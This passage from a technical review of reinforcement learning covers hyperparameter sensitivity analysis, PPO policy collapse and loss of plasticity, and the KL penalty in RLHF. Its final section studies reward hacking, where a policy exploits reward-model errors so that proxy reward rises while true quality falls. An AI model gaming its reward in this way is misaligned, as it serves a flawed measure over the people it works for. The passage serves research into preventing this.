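A calculation shows why rare combinations have this effect. Suppose a run fails only if three settings each take one particular value out of four. Changing any one of the three would prevent every failure, yet each has an importance score of only about 5% of the variance, because most runs with one bad value lack at least one of the other two. Interactions account for the remaining 86%, and half of that comes from the three-way interaction. Klein and Hutter calculated shares for pairs of settings but considered larger combinations infeasible.

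When Klein and Hutter repeated the analysis on only the best 1% and the best 10% of configurations, other settings became important too. They also changed one setting at a time in the best configuration for one dataset. Switching the activation function in one layer raised the error by 34% or 40%, depending on the layer, while doubling the learning rate raised it by less than 1%. These results help someone who already has a good configuration, but they don't show what caused the extreme errors, because the analysis leaves those runs out.

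As in the cart-pole sweep, a global ranking can be a poor guide to the best configurations. Runge, Stoll and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Design RNA*, used PPO to find RNA sequences that fold into a required shape, and searched over 14 settings. fANOVA ranked the learning rate, the entropy weight, the shape of the reward and the width of the network highest. But when it averaged over the other settings, even the best values solved only about 35% of the validation problems, while the best configurations solved almost 90%. Runge and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so we can't tell from their data whether a poor result came from the settings or from an unlucky seed.

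### Modelling failure and score separately

A better approach is to fit two models to the same sweep. One uses all the runs to predict the probability p(h) that configuration h fails. The other uses only the surviving runs to predict the score m(h) of a run that survives. If a failure scores 0, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score} \mid h] = \left(1 - p(h)\right) m(h).$$

In the example, the failure model predicts a 60% chance of failure in the risky cell and 0% in the others. fANOVA attributes one third of the variance in these probabilities to the learning rate, one third to β and one third to their interaction. In the model of surviving runs, the learning rate accounts for all of the variance. Together, the two models show that β matters only for preventing failure, and that the best choice is a high learning rate with a high β.

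Separate models also help when no configuration has both the lowest failure rate and the highest score. Suppose β has to stay low for some other reason. The high learning rate then has the better average only if (1 − p) × 104 is more than 100, which means the failure rate p must be below 3.8%. Confirming this at 95% confidence would take 77 runs without a failure, which few people would do to gain four points.

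Raguet and Marrel (2018), in *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures*, make a similar distinction for computer models in general. Target sensitivity analysis measures how much each input affects whether the output falls in a critical range. Conditional sensitivity analysis measures how much each input matters within that range. They stress that the two analyses can give very different results. If the range of interest is survival, β gets one third of the importance in the target analysis and none in the conditional analysis.

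One method Raguet and Marrel review for the first analysis replaces each output with 1 if it is in the critical range and 0 otherwise, then calculates the variance shares as usual. They assume that the same inputs always produce the same output, which isn't true in RL. Across individual runs in the example, the settings explain only 53% of the variance in failure, and the seed explains the rest.

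The failure model can be a classification forest (a random forest that predicts categories) or a logistic regression. If some settings never fail, the coefficients of an ordinary logistic regression grow without limit, but a penalty on large coefficients prevents this. The model of surviving runs is harder to correct, because the runs that survive a risky configuration may be unusual, so their scores don't show what the failed runs would have scored had they survived.

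### Regional sensitivity analysis

A simpler method can help narrow down a long list of settings before anyone fits a model. Spear and Hornberger introduced regional sensitivity analysis in 1980 for environmental models. It is also known as Monte Carlo filtering, and *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026) describes it as especially useful for outcomes that are binary or depend on a threshold. Ratto, Pagano and Young (2007), in *Factor Mapping and Metamodelling*, set out the procedure, which for a training sweep would be:

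1. Draw configurations at random from the chosen ranges, varying every setting at once.
2. Train each configuration and label the run as failed or surviving.
3. For each setting, compare its values in the failed runs with its values in the surviving runs.

The comparison uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance,

$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{failed}}(x) - F_{\text{surviving}}(x) \right|,$$

where F(x) is the share of runs in a group whose setting is x or lower. D is 0 if the setting has the same distribution in both groups and 1 if a single cut-off separates them completely.

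With 100 runs in each cell of the example, 60 runs fail and 340 survive.

| Group | Share with a high learning rate | Share with a low β |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 100% | 100% |
| Surviving | 41% | 41% |

D is 0.59 for both the learning rate and β, even though β had no importance when the failures were dropped. Failed runs have higher learning rates and lower values of β.

As with fANOVA, the result depends on how the researchers sample the settings. Ratto and colleagues applied the method to a model of the early stage of an epidemic to find what makes an infection die out. With one assumed distribution of contact rates, D was 0.96 for the chance of infection per contact and 0.37 for the contact rate. With the same equations but a distribution concentrated on lower contact rates, the order reversed, with D at 0.25 for the chance of infection and 0.75 for the contact rate.

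D also varies by chance. For a setting that has no effect, it exceeds

$$1.36\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_{\text{failed}}} + \frac{1}{n_{\text{surviving}}}}$$

only about 5% of the time. If 15 of 100 runs fail, this threshold is 0.38, so a distance of 0.59 would stand out. In a sweep of 27 runs, the size of Spangher and colleagues' grid for each algorithm and task, the same failure rate would produce about four failures. The threshold would then be about 0.74, and the effects of both settings would probably go unnoticed. The formula is only approximate with so few failures, but no other test could extract much from four of them either. Checking ten settings makes matters worse, since there is a 40% chance that at least one harmless setting will cross its threshold.

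Other fields can do far more runs. Dynare, a program for analysing economic models, samples 2,048 configurations by default (Dynare, *Performing sensitivity analysis*). Ratto and colleagues still describe low statistical power as a common problem. In large models with more than 20 inputs, often barely 5% of the runs are acceptable, which leaves very few acceptable runs to compare with the rest.

The formula assumes that the settings are drawn independently for each run, so five seeds of the same configuration don't count as five draws. For this kind of screening, 100 configurations with one seed each are more informative than 20 configurations with five seeds each. The distance also requires values with a natural order. Raguet and Marrel consider it particularly unsuitable for categories, such as the choice of optimiser. For these, comparing each option's failure rate directly makes more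 sense.

### Interactions that the distance misses

A large D is good evidence that a setting matters, but a small D doesn't rule the setting out. Ratto and colleagues give an example with two inputs centred on zero, where a run counts as a success if their product is positive. Each input is equally likely to be positive or negative in successful and failed runs, so D is zero for both, even though together they determine every outcome.

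The same thing could happen in RL if a sweep combines different kinds of failure. Suppose runs diverge numerically when the learning rate is high and the batch is small, and never learn when the learning rate is low and the batch is large. If both count as failures, half the failed runs and half the surviving runs have a high learning rate, so D is 0 for the learning rate, as it is for the batch size. Analysing numerical divergence alone reveals the cause. Every diverged run has a high learning rate, compared with a third of the other runs, so D is 0.67.

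This is a strong reason to record the kind of failure, not just that one occurred. If the kinds of failure are not known in advance, clustering may help. *Inverting Regional Sensitivity Analysis to reveal sensitive model behaviors* (2022) describes versions of the method that first group the outputs into a few dominant behaviours and then look for the inputs associated with each.

A classification tree can find combinations of settings associated with one kind of failure. At each step, it splits the runs at the value of one setting that best separates failures from survivors. In the two-by-two example, it might split on the learning rate first. None of the 200 runs with a low learning rate failed, so it then splits only the other 200, on β. The resulting rule is that 60 of 100 runs fail with a high learning rate and a low β.

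Trees can miss interactions too. In Ratto and colleagues' product example, splitting either input at zero leaves the success rate at 50% on both sides, so a tree that only accepts splits with an immediate benefit may not split at all. *Sensitivity analysis based on regional splits and regression trees (SARS-RT)*, by Pappenberger, Iorgulescu and Beven, uses many trees and chooses the splits partly at random. Some trees may therefore make a first split that has no immediate benefit but allows a useful second one. Ratto and colleagues caution that tree-based methods for mapping good regions can also lack statistical power.

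A second round of training runs is often more useful than a more elaborate analysis of the first. In the example with two kinds of failure, researchers could fix the batch size at its small value and draw new learning rates. All the failures would then have high learning rates and all the survivors low ones, so D would rise from 0 to 1.

New runs also give a fairer estimate of the failure rate in a region that a tree has identified as risky, because some of the failures that led to its selection may have been bad luck. Researchers should analyse the second round separately or weight its runs, because pooling the two rounds without weights would overrepresent that region.

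### How sharp the boundary is

The number of extra runs needed depends on the shape of the boundary between settings that work and settings that fail. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, mapped this boundary for a network with one hidden layer of 16 units. The study used separate learning rates for the layer's incoming and outgoing weights and trained the network at every point on a fine grid of the two, with the same initial weights and data each time. The boundary between training that converged and training that diverged numerically was fractal rather than smooth, with new detail at every level of magnification over more than ten orders of magnitude.

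The result held in all six versions of the experiment, including one that trained on small random batches. The boundary's dimension measures how intricate it is, from 1 for a smooth curve to 2 for a boundary so tangled that it fills an area. Sohl-Dickstein's estimates ranged from 1.17 to 1.98.

Torkamandi (2025), in *Mapping the Edge of Chaos*, found dimensions from 1.54 to 1.98 for a small language model with 95,973 parameters, trained to predict characters in Shakespeare. These figures need some caution because randomly scattered points on a grid would also give a dimension near 2. Torkamandi also counted a run as converged only if its losses met fixed cut-offs, so part of the intricate pattern may come from runs that finished just above or below them.

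A fractal boundary doesn't require a complicated network. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) added cosine ripples to simple loss functions and found fractal boundaries once the ripples were large enough that the loss no longer curved upward everywhere. According to the paper, a fractal band can be so narrow that an experiment with too few samples misses it.

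These experiments are limited evidence about RL because they all concern numerical divergence in supervised training or simple optimisation, and the neural network experiments kept the initial weights fixed. Sohl-Dickstein also chose the regions to magnify by hand and notes that some parts of the boundary are not fractal. In RL, a new seed changes the initial weights and the data, so it probably also moves the boundary. Over many seeds, even very jagged boundaries could blur into a band in which the probability of failure rises gradually. Someone choosing between learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.0003 needs to know the width of that band but doesn't need detail a million times finer.

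RL sweeps suggest the broad pattern is sometimes simple. *ARLBench* (2024) found some RL landscapes with a single peak and little interaction between settings, and others with several peaks. Its maps average over ten seeds, so they don't show how jagged the boundary is for any one seed. In the self-consistency experiments described earlier, none of the repeat runs outside the boundary zone changed outcome, which also suggests that the zone is fairly narrow. Song and colleagues measured a boundary in learning rate and staleness for GRPO, which a later section covers.

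Some common search methods are unreliable when the boundary between working and failing settings is blurred or jagged. Bisection, for example, starts with one learning rate that works and one that fails, then repeatedly tests the midpoint. This assumes that the outcome changes only once between them. If outcomes are mixed, the search can end at an isolated failure instead of the boundary. Running several seeds at each of many points across the interval gives a curve of failure probability. Runs far from the boundary on either side add little to that curve.

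The best settings are typically near the edge of instability, as Sohl-Dickstein notes, so tuning for the highest score also tends to lead towards that edge. A safety margin is therefore sensible. Ratto and colleagues studied a chemical reactor with two control settings, which stayed stable whenever the first was above about 5. When they allowed for uncertainty in the reactor's physical properties, some combinations that had looked safe became unstable. They suggested keeping the first setting above 6 and the second below 4. In RL, the uncertainty might come from a new dataset, different hardware or a longer run.

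Ratto and colleagues' examples come from chemistry, economics and epidemiology, so using the full procedure for RLHF is an extrapolation. Spangher and colleagues' RLHF sweep doesn't test it, because they ranked the algorithms by selected runs. A first trial could train a small language model under 100 configurations, with one seed each, and label collapse and reward hacking separately. A second round of perhaps 40 runs could then cover the region where the failure model's predictions are least certain. The main risk is that short runs on a small model would miss failures that appear only late in training or at a larger scale, so the chosen configuration would still need a few full-length runs.

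## Diagnosing policy collapse in long PPO runs

Some PPO runs collapse only after most experiments would have ended. Researchers typically train simulated robots for about 3 million steps. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained them for up to 100 million steps and found that PPO's returns later fell substantially.

### Collapse on a task that never changes

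Policy collapse is clearest in a simulated ant-like robot walking on ground with constant friction. Dohare and colleagues ran PPO on it 30 times for 50 million steps each. The average return rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. By 20 million steps, the ant was failing in every episode and could not relearn to walk efficiently. PPO's performance also deteriorated on two other simulated robots, Hopper and Walker.

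Dohare and colleagues attribute the failure to both forgetting and loss of plasticity. Forgetting explains why the return fell, but not why it stayed low. An untrained network had learned the same task in 3 million steps, so the old network must have become worse at learning than a new one.

The policy and value networks each had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. During the collapse, most of these neurons became dormant and the average size of the weights grew steadily. The stable rank, which measures how many independent patterns a layer's neurons produce, fell sharply. If all 256 neurons rise and fall together, they carry no more information than one neuron.

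These changes accompany the collapse, but that alone doesn't show that they cause it, and interventions are better evidence. L2 regularisation, which pulls every weight towards zero at each update, prevented the collapse on the ant, but only at a fairly high strength of 0.001. Weaker values allowed large declines, and stronger ones kept the return low throughout. Even at 0.001, the weights became so small that the policy could not strongly favour good actions. Some decline remained on Walker.

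Continual backpropagation (CBP in the earlier SlipperyAnt comparison) replaces the least useful neurons one at a time. It measures usefulness as the size of a neuron's output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. Each new neuron starts with random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, so it has no immediate effect on the policy. Because its measured usefulness also starts at zero, the algorithm protects it from replacement for 10,000 updates. In these PPO experiments, the algorithm replaced roughly one neuron per layer every 40 to 80 updates.

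With continual backpropagation and a weak L2 penalty of 0.0001, the ant kept improving for all 50 million steps. Few neurons became dormant, the stable rank stayed high and the weights hardly grew. The combination also prevented the decline on Hopper and Walker. It is still sensitive to the replacement rate, and without the L2 penalty, continual backpropagation was highly sensitive to its settings in general. The method also often failed in McCutcheon and colleagues' SlipperyAnt runs.

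The learning curves in this study are averages, so 30 sudden collapses at different times would look like one gradual decline.

### How a policy stops responding to its surroundings

In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues recorded the state of the policy network throughout individual training runs. They trained PPO with its usual settings on six Atari games and four simulated robots, testing two activation functions on each robot.

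An activation function converts a neuron's pre-activation, the weighted sum of its inputs, into its output. ReLU returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, while tanh maps it to between −1 and 1. The network computes its action probabilities from the outputs of its last hidden layer, which are called its features. On Atari, the network has 512 features for each game situation. The rank of the features is the number of independent directions needed to reproduce 99% of their variation across a batch.

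With ReLU, a full collapse proceeded as follows:

1. The pre-activations in the last hidden layer grew. This happened in every game and on every robot.
2. The feature rank fell, so the network distinguished fewer and fewer situations. The rank declined in five of the six games and seven of the eight robot cases.
3. Neurons died, meaning that their pre-activations were negative, and their outputs zero, in every state in the batch.
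4. Once all the neurons in the layer were dead, only the constant bias terms in the output layer still affected the policy. It gave the same action probabilities in every state.

Performance collapsed in three of the six games and on three of the four robots, so a declining rank was more common than a collapse, at least within the length of these runs. Moalla and colleagues reproduced the collapse with a separate, widely used PPO program to rule out a bug in their own.

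The final policy on Atari had high entropy because its actions were nearly equally likely. This is the opposite of the entropy collapse that often affects language models. Someone who logs only entropy might think the Atari policy was exploring well. The warning sign is that the action probabilities no longer vary between states. On robots with continuous actions, this variation sometimes grew very large instead of disappearing.

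A layer of dead ReLU neurons has almost no way to recover. The gradient for a neuron's outgoing weights is proportional to its output, which is zero. The gradient for its incoming weights is also zero, because a small change in a negative pre-activation doesn't change the output. Training can still change only the output layer's biases, which can't make the policy respond to the state.

Moalla and colleagues also measured plasticity directly. They took copies of the network saved at different points in training and trained each to imitate a randomly initialised network, using the same number of updates. Later copies did worse, and the error rose sharply around the time the rank collapsed. The value network usually still had a high rank at that point, so its deterioration probably did not start the policy's collapse. The exception was Gravitar, a game with few rewards, where the value network's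 rank collapsed first.

Using more epochs per batch made the pre-activations grow faster and the policy collapse sooner. Moalla and colleagues compared 4, 6 and 8 epochs on Atari, and 10, 15 and 20 on the robots. When they extended training on Phoenix, another Atari game, to 200 million steps, PPO collapsed even with the standard 4 epochs. Using 4 epochs only delayed the collapse, but someone running a shorter sweep could easily conclude that 4 epochs prevent it and 8 cause it. Widening the clip range sometimes hastened the collapse and sometimes delayed it.

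### Why clipping does not prevent the collapse

PPO's clip works on one state at a time, so updates on other states can still push an action's probability past the limit. In a healthy network, different states activate different combinations of neurons, so an update on one state has little effect on most others. When the rank of the network's representation collapses, all states depend on the same few features.

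Moalla and colleagues illustrate the problem with two states, x and y, and a network with a single working neuron. Suppose the neuron's output φ is 1 in state x and 3 in state y. There are two actions, and the probability of the first is

$$\pi(a_1 \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w\,\varphi(s)}},$$

where w is the difference between the two actions' output weights. At the start w is 0, so the probability is 0.5 in both states. The action had a positive advantage in both, and the clip range ε is 0.1, so the objective stops rewarding increases once the probability reaches 0.55.

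| w | Probability in x | Ratio in x | Probability in y | Ratio in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 0.067 | 0.517 | 1.03 | 0.550 | 1.10 |
| 0.134 | 0.533 | 1.07 | 0.599 | 1.20 |
| 0.201 | 0.550 | 1.10 | 0.646 | 1.29 |

When w reaches 0.067, state y hits its clip limit and stops contributing gradient. State x is still below its limit, so updates on x keep raising w to 0.201. By then the ratio in y is 1.29, far outside the clip range. If the neuron's output in y were 10 instead of 3, the ratio would reach 1.76.

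A tanh neuron can also have outputs with opposite signs in different states. If its output is 1 in state x and −1 in state y, every update that makes the action more likely in one state makes it less likely in the other, even though the action was good in both.

The training runs fit this explanation. Before the features degraded, Moalla and colleagues found no clear relationship between their rank and how far the ratios strayed. On Atari, the ratios went far outside the clip range once the rank had fallen to single digits. On the robots, some ratios went towards zero or infinity just before the collapse. This suggests a vicious circle in which poor features allow larger policy changes, which damage the features further. It doesn't explain why the rank starts to fall, which Moalla and colleagues leave open.

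The probability ratios return to the clip range after a collapse because the policy has almost stopped changing. Someone who checks them only at the end of a run would see nothing wrong.

### Adam's memory of old gradients

Adam, PPO's usual optimiser, may be part of the problem. It keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. Each update moves the weight by the learning rate times the first average, divided by the square root of the second. With the standard settings, Adam multiplies the old average of gradients by 0.9 and the old average of squares by 0.999 at each update, so the first reflects roughly the last 10 updates and the second roughly the last 1,000.

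If the gradients suddenly grow, Adam's average of the gradients adjusts much faster than its average of their squares when the decay rates are the default 0.9 and 0.999. Suppose a weight's gradients have fluctuated around zero with a typical size of 1, and then ten in a row equal 100. The average gradient is now about 65, but the square root of the average squared gradient is about 10, so Adam moves the weight by 6.5 times the learning rate. With both decay rates at 0.99, the average gradient is about 10 and the square root is about 31, so the step is only 0.3 times the learning rate.

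Setting Adam's two decay rates equal guarantees that no step exceeds the learning rate, because the average gradient can't exceed the root-mean-square gradient when both use the same weighting. With the standard rates, a step can be up to about 7.3 times the learning rate.

Such jumps in the gradient are plausible in RL because the objective keeps changing. *Adam on Local Time* (2024) points out that agents learn from data collected under a changing policy, and that many also learn from targets based on their own value predictions. Adam's averages may therefore reflect an earlier objective.

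In 2023, Dohare, Lan and Mahmood proposed matching Adam's two decay rates to prevent policy collapse. When Dohare and colleagues later set both to 0.99, the largest weight changes became much smaller, and the ant's performance still fell, but less severely. Moalla and colleagues tried setting both to 0.9 and, separately, clearing Adam's averages before training on each new batch. On Atari, both changes slowed the growth of the pre-activations and raised the feature rank, and in some cases they improved performance. Neither prevented collapse, and both led to poor results on Gravitar. Adam's large steps therefore seem to contribute to collapse without fully explaining it.

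### Restraining the features and weights

Moalla and colleagues' own remedy, Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO), limits how fast the features change. It adds a penalty to PPO's loss,

$$L^{\text{PFO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \left\lVert z_\theta(s_t) - z_{\text{old}}(s_t) \right\rVert^2\right],$$

where z is the list of pre-activations in the last hidden layer and "old" refers to the policy that collected the batch. A second version covers the earlier layers too. The penalty applies to the pre-activations rather than the outputs because a dead neuron's output provides no gradient.

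PFO had the most consistent benefits of the remedies Moalla and colleagues tested. On Phoenix and Name This Game, another Atari game, the networks had fewer dead neurons and a higher rank, the probability ratios strayed less, and no run collapsed. Each game had 15 runs, with five seeds at each of three epoch counts, which is too few to rule out occasional collapses. Longer runs might also fail more often. The team didn't tune the strength of the penalty beyond choosing the power of ten that made it about as large as PPO's main objective, which suggests that PFO may not need careful tuning.

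Another option is to let the policy and value networks share all their layers except the last, so that the features have to support value predictions as well as actions. Sharing reduced collapse on Phoenix and Name This Game, where rewards are frequent, but on Gravitar, where rewards are rare, the shared features collapsed completely and performance also collapsed.

To check whether scarce rewards were responsible, Moalla and colleagues randomly hid 90% of the rewards in Phoenix. Sharing then made performance worse instead of better. This is fairly strong evidence, because the game stayed the same. They caution that the rule may not hold across different kinds of environment, such as an Atari game and a robot.

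Weight clipping directly limits the growth of the weights. In *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning*, Elsayed, Lan and colleagues (2024) draw a layer's initial weights from a range between −s and s. After every update, they set any weight above κs to κs and any weight below −κs to −κs. In a layer with 64 inputs, s might be 0.125, so κ = 3 would keep every weight between −0.375 and 0.375. Unlike L2 regularisation, weight clipping leaves weights within the limits unchanged.

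Elsayed and colleagues ran PPO 30 times on each of several simulated robots, using networks with two hidden layers of 64 tanh neurons. Without weight clipping, the average return gradually fell, even though the learning rate decreased to zero over the run. With clipping, the return kept rising, the KL divergence between successive policies stayed small, and fewer neurons became saturated (their outputs stuck near −1 or 1).

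These results show that weight clipping can help where PPO collapses, but not whether it does harm elsewhere, because Elsayed and colleagues left out the robots on which PPO didn't collapse. Weight clipping also adds a setting to tune, κ. They tried values of 1, 3 and 5 and reported the one with the best return over training. Too tight a limit could prevent the network from representing a good policy, a risk they leave to future work.

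### When exploration noise shrinks

*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia et al., 2026) offers a different explanation for collapse on robots. Robot policies usually draw each action from a bell curve. The network computes the mean, and the standard deviation determines how much the robot explores. PPO learns both, and the standard deviation often shrinks during training.

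A small standard deviation makes the policy very sensitive to changes in the mean. If an update moves the mean 0.05 towards an action that was one standard deviation above it, the probability ratio for that action is 1.05 when the standard deviation is 1, but 1.45 when it is 0.1, which is well outside the usual clip range.

The gradient of the action's log probability with respect to the mean μ is (a − μ)/d², where d is the standard deviation. A typical action is about d away from the mean, so the gradient grows roughly as 1/d, while the curvature of the objective grows as 1/d². For plain gradient descent, the largest stable learning rate is inversely proportional to the curvature, so reducing the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 lowers that rate by a factor of 100.

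Grieco and colleagues proved lower bounds with this scaling for PPO's clipped objective, under some mathematical conditions. They tested the relationship on a simulated robot arm, using 30 seeds. Every 500 iterations, they abruptly reset the standard deviation to its initial value and left the rest of the policy unchanged. The gradient and curvature changed roughly as predicted. Growing gradients could also explain why setting Adam's two decay rates equal helps, since the standard rates produce oversized steps when gradients increase.

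They also repeated Dohare and colleagues' experiment with an ant on changing friction, using 100 seeds, and found that the standard deviation shrank as the return collapsed. They then tried two changes to standard PPO:

- They let the standard deviation shrink as usual but lowered the learning rate in proportion to its square. PPO no longer collapsed, but its return levelled off slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the successful methods.
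- They made the standard deviation follow the same path as in runs with L2 regularisation and matched Adam rates. PPO then did about as well as those runs, without either change.

The second result is strong evidence that, on this task, L2 regularisation works largely by keeping exploration noise from disappearing. The noise also complicates comparisons between methods. Dohare and colleagues measured returns with the noise switched on, and continual backpropagation scored higher than L2. When Grieco and colleagues switched the noise off and used only the mean action, continual backpropagation scored about 20% lower than L2.

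Grieco and colleagues go further and argue that the standard deviation alone can explain why these remedies work. The evidence doesn't support this as a general claim. Atari policies choose from a fixed list of actions, so they have no standard deviation, yet they also collapse, and with high entropy. Dead neurons and vanishing noise may be separate causes of collapse, or they may reinforce each other on robots.

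Exploration noise also affected how well a trained policy adapted. Grieco and colleagues locked one joint of the simulated arm and continued training. Resetting the standard deviation to 1 let the policies solve the altered task within 100 iterations. The researchers then tested one policy from each method on a real robot arm, with 50 target positions. The average score was 0.045 with the reset and about −0.01 with each of three entropy weights. The difference between these particular policies is reliable across the targets, but testing one policy per method gives little evidence of how much the result would vary between training runs.

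### Loss of plasticity without collapse

A network can lose plasticity without its policy collapsing. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) trained PPO on small maze tasks and CoinRun, a platform game, with five seeds per method. They changed the levels or scrambled the images between rounds of training, and PPO learned less well in later rounds than a freshly initialised network. This happened even when the new levels were of the same kind as the old ones. But they found no policy collapse in longer runs without such changes.

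Larger weights and more dead neurons both correlated with worse performance across the methods Juliani and Ash compared. When they considered several measures together, weight size still predicted performance in training, but the number of dead neurons no longer improved the prediction. Counting dead neurons may therefore reveal the problem later than tracking weights, although these correlations don't establish a cause.

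Several remedies designed for other kinds of RL failed with PPO. Plasticity injection, which freezes the old output layer and adds a fresh one, did worse in the maze than no remedy at all. The best results came from combining layer normalisation, which rescales the activity within each layer, with a gentle version of Shrink & Perturb applied after every update. Layer normalisation alone restored performance on the training levels but was unreliable on new ones.

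The speed of a decline may help identify its cause. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined value networks on simulated robots with noisy observations, and found that loss of plasticity and overfitting to early data tended to cause gradual declines, while unstable value estimates were catastrophic. The study didn't involve PPO, but its results are a reason to also check for unstable value estimates when a single run collapses suddenly.

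### Larger networks and normalisation layers

Almost all the evidence on policy collapse in this section comes from small networks without normalisation layers. Moalla and colleagues used a network with two layers of 64 neurons for robot tasks and a small image network for Atari. They did not use weight decay or transformers, the design behind most language models, and they warn that other networks may behave differently.

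Supervised experiments suggest that size reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Dohare and colleagues trained networks with 100, 1,000 or 10,000 neurons per layer on a long series of digit recognition tasks. The smallest network lost the most plasticity, but even the largest lost some. They also trained an 18-layer image network with batch normalisation, which rescales activity using statistics from each batch, and gradually added new classes of image. By the time it had learned 100 classes, its accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch, a much smaller loss than the total failure of the ant.

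The evidence on normalisation is mixed. In Dohare and colleagues' digit experiments, a form of batch normalisation improved accuracy at first but reduced it later. Juliani and Ash had better results with layer normalisation in PPO. In the 2026 study of value networks, plasticity still dropped after each reset when layer normalisation was combined with periodic resets, while resets alone eventually reached a stage with almost no drop. Adding normalisation layers is therefore reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee a long run will be safe.

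This problem should be smaller in RLHF for several reasons. Language models are far larger, have normalisation layers and start from extensive pretraining. Their layers also add to a running signal instead of replacing it, so a dead layer would not cut the output off from the input. Many of their RL runs are also short, whereas Moalla and colleagues' robot policies went through almost 800,000 updates in 5 million steps, even with the fewest epochs. Dohare and colleagues expect methods that preserve plasticity to bring only small gains when fine-tuning covers few tasks.

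The argument about clipping applies more widely than the evidence about dead neurons, because in any network an update on one state can push another state's probability ratio past its clip limit, to the extent that the two states share features. Experiments on simulated ants and Atari games can't show how often this happens in language models or whether it contributes to their collapses.

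## Setting the KL penalty to limit reward hacking

The usual defence against reward hacking in RLHF is the KL penalty, whose strength depends on the coefficient β. Researchers disagree about whether the penalty leads to better policies or only stops training from going too far.

### The policy that the objective favours

The RLHF objective, reward minus β times KL distance, has an exact solution:

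$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref exp(r/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best one, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

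The term β log Z is the same for every policy. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) explains that DPO relies on the same formula. The difference in reward between two answers to one prompt doesn't depend on Z, so DPO can train the policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

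The exponential makes errors in the reward model dangerous. Suppose the reference policy produces one kind of bad answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model scores it 3 points above all other answers. The table shows how often the optimal policy produces it.

| β | Factor exp(3/β) | Share of bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 403 | 4% |
| 0.3 | 22,000 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 3.3 million | 99.7% |

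Bad answers become the majority once β falls below about 3/log(10,000), or 0.33. Near this value, a small change in β switches the policy between mostly good and mostly bad answers. The threshold depends on the size of the reward model's worst error and on how often the reference policy already gives that kind of answer. The reward model's average accuracy is a poor guide to either.

In real training, reward models have many errors of different sizes, so the transition is more gradual than in this example. Training also starts at the reference policy and often ends long before the policy reaches the optimum, so a β that is too low can look safe in a short run.

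### The gold reward experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as a policy moves away from its reference policy. Human judging would have required a huge number of labels, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" judge instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy and tracked its true quality with the gold model.

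The proxy reward kept rising, but the gold reward rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, the gold reward in RL followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but this β has nothing to do with the KL coefficient.) The peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold reward equals b times d. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the curve has these values:

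| d | KL distance | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2.2 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 80 | 1.1 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |

The starting policy scores 0, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. At a KL distance of 148, all the improvement is gone. Stopping at half the best d loses about 15% of the peak, whereas going to twice the best d loses 39%, so stopping a little early is safer than stopping a little late.

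The peak also moves a lot when the reward model changes. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a stayed nearly constant across proxy reward model sizes, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. If b in the example fell from 0.4 to 0.3, the peak would move from a KL distance of 20 to 106. A limit that suits one reward model may be far too tight or too loose for another. Policy size mattered less, as policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL distance, although the larger one gained less from RL.

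These KL distances apply only to RL. Best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, has a KL distance of about 10 even with n = 60,000. PPO needs a far larger KL distance for the same improvement, partly because it also changes the policy in ways that don't affect the reward.

### Is β only a way of stopping early?

Gao and colleagues ran almost all their RL experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one and varied β, the penalty increased the proxy reward at a given KL distance but did not change the gold reward at that distance. They concluded that the penalty acted like early stopping.

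The optimum formula probably explains this result. π* has the highest proxy reward of all policies at a given KL distance, so the penalty helps PPO collect more proxy reward per unit of distance, but some of that extra reward comes from the proxy's mistakes. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be particularly sensitive to other settings, and they mostly used PPO's defaults.

Even if they are right, β can still affect how often runs fail. Without a penalty, KL distance in their runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If an unpenalised run with the curve above peaks at step 1,000, its gold reward will be 39% below the peak at step 2,000. A penalised run that settles near the peak can continue to step 2,000 without that loss. Early stopping gives the same result only if someone measures the gold reward often enough to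 know when to stop.

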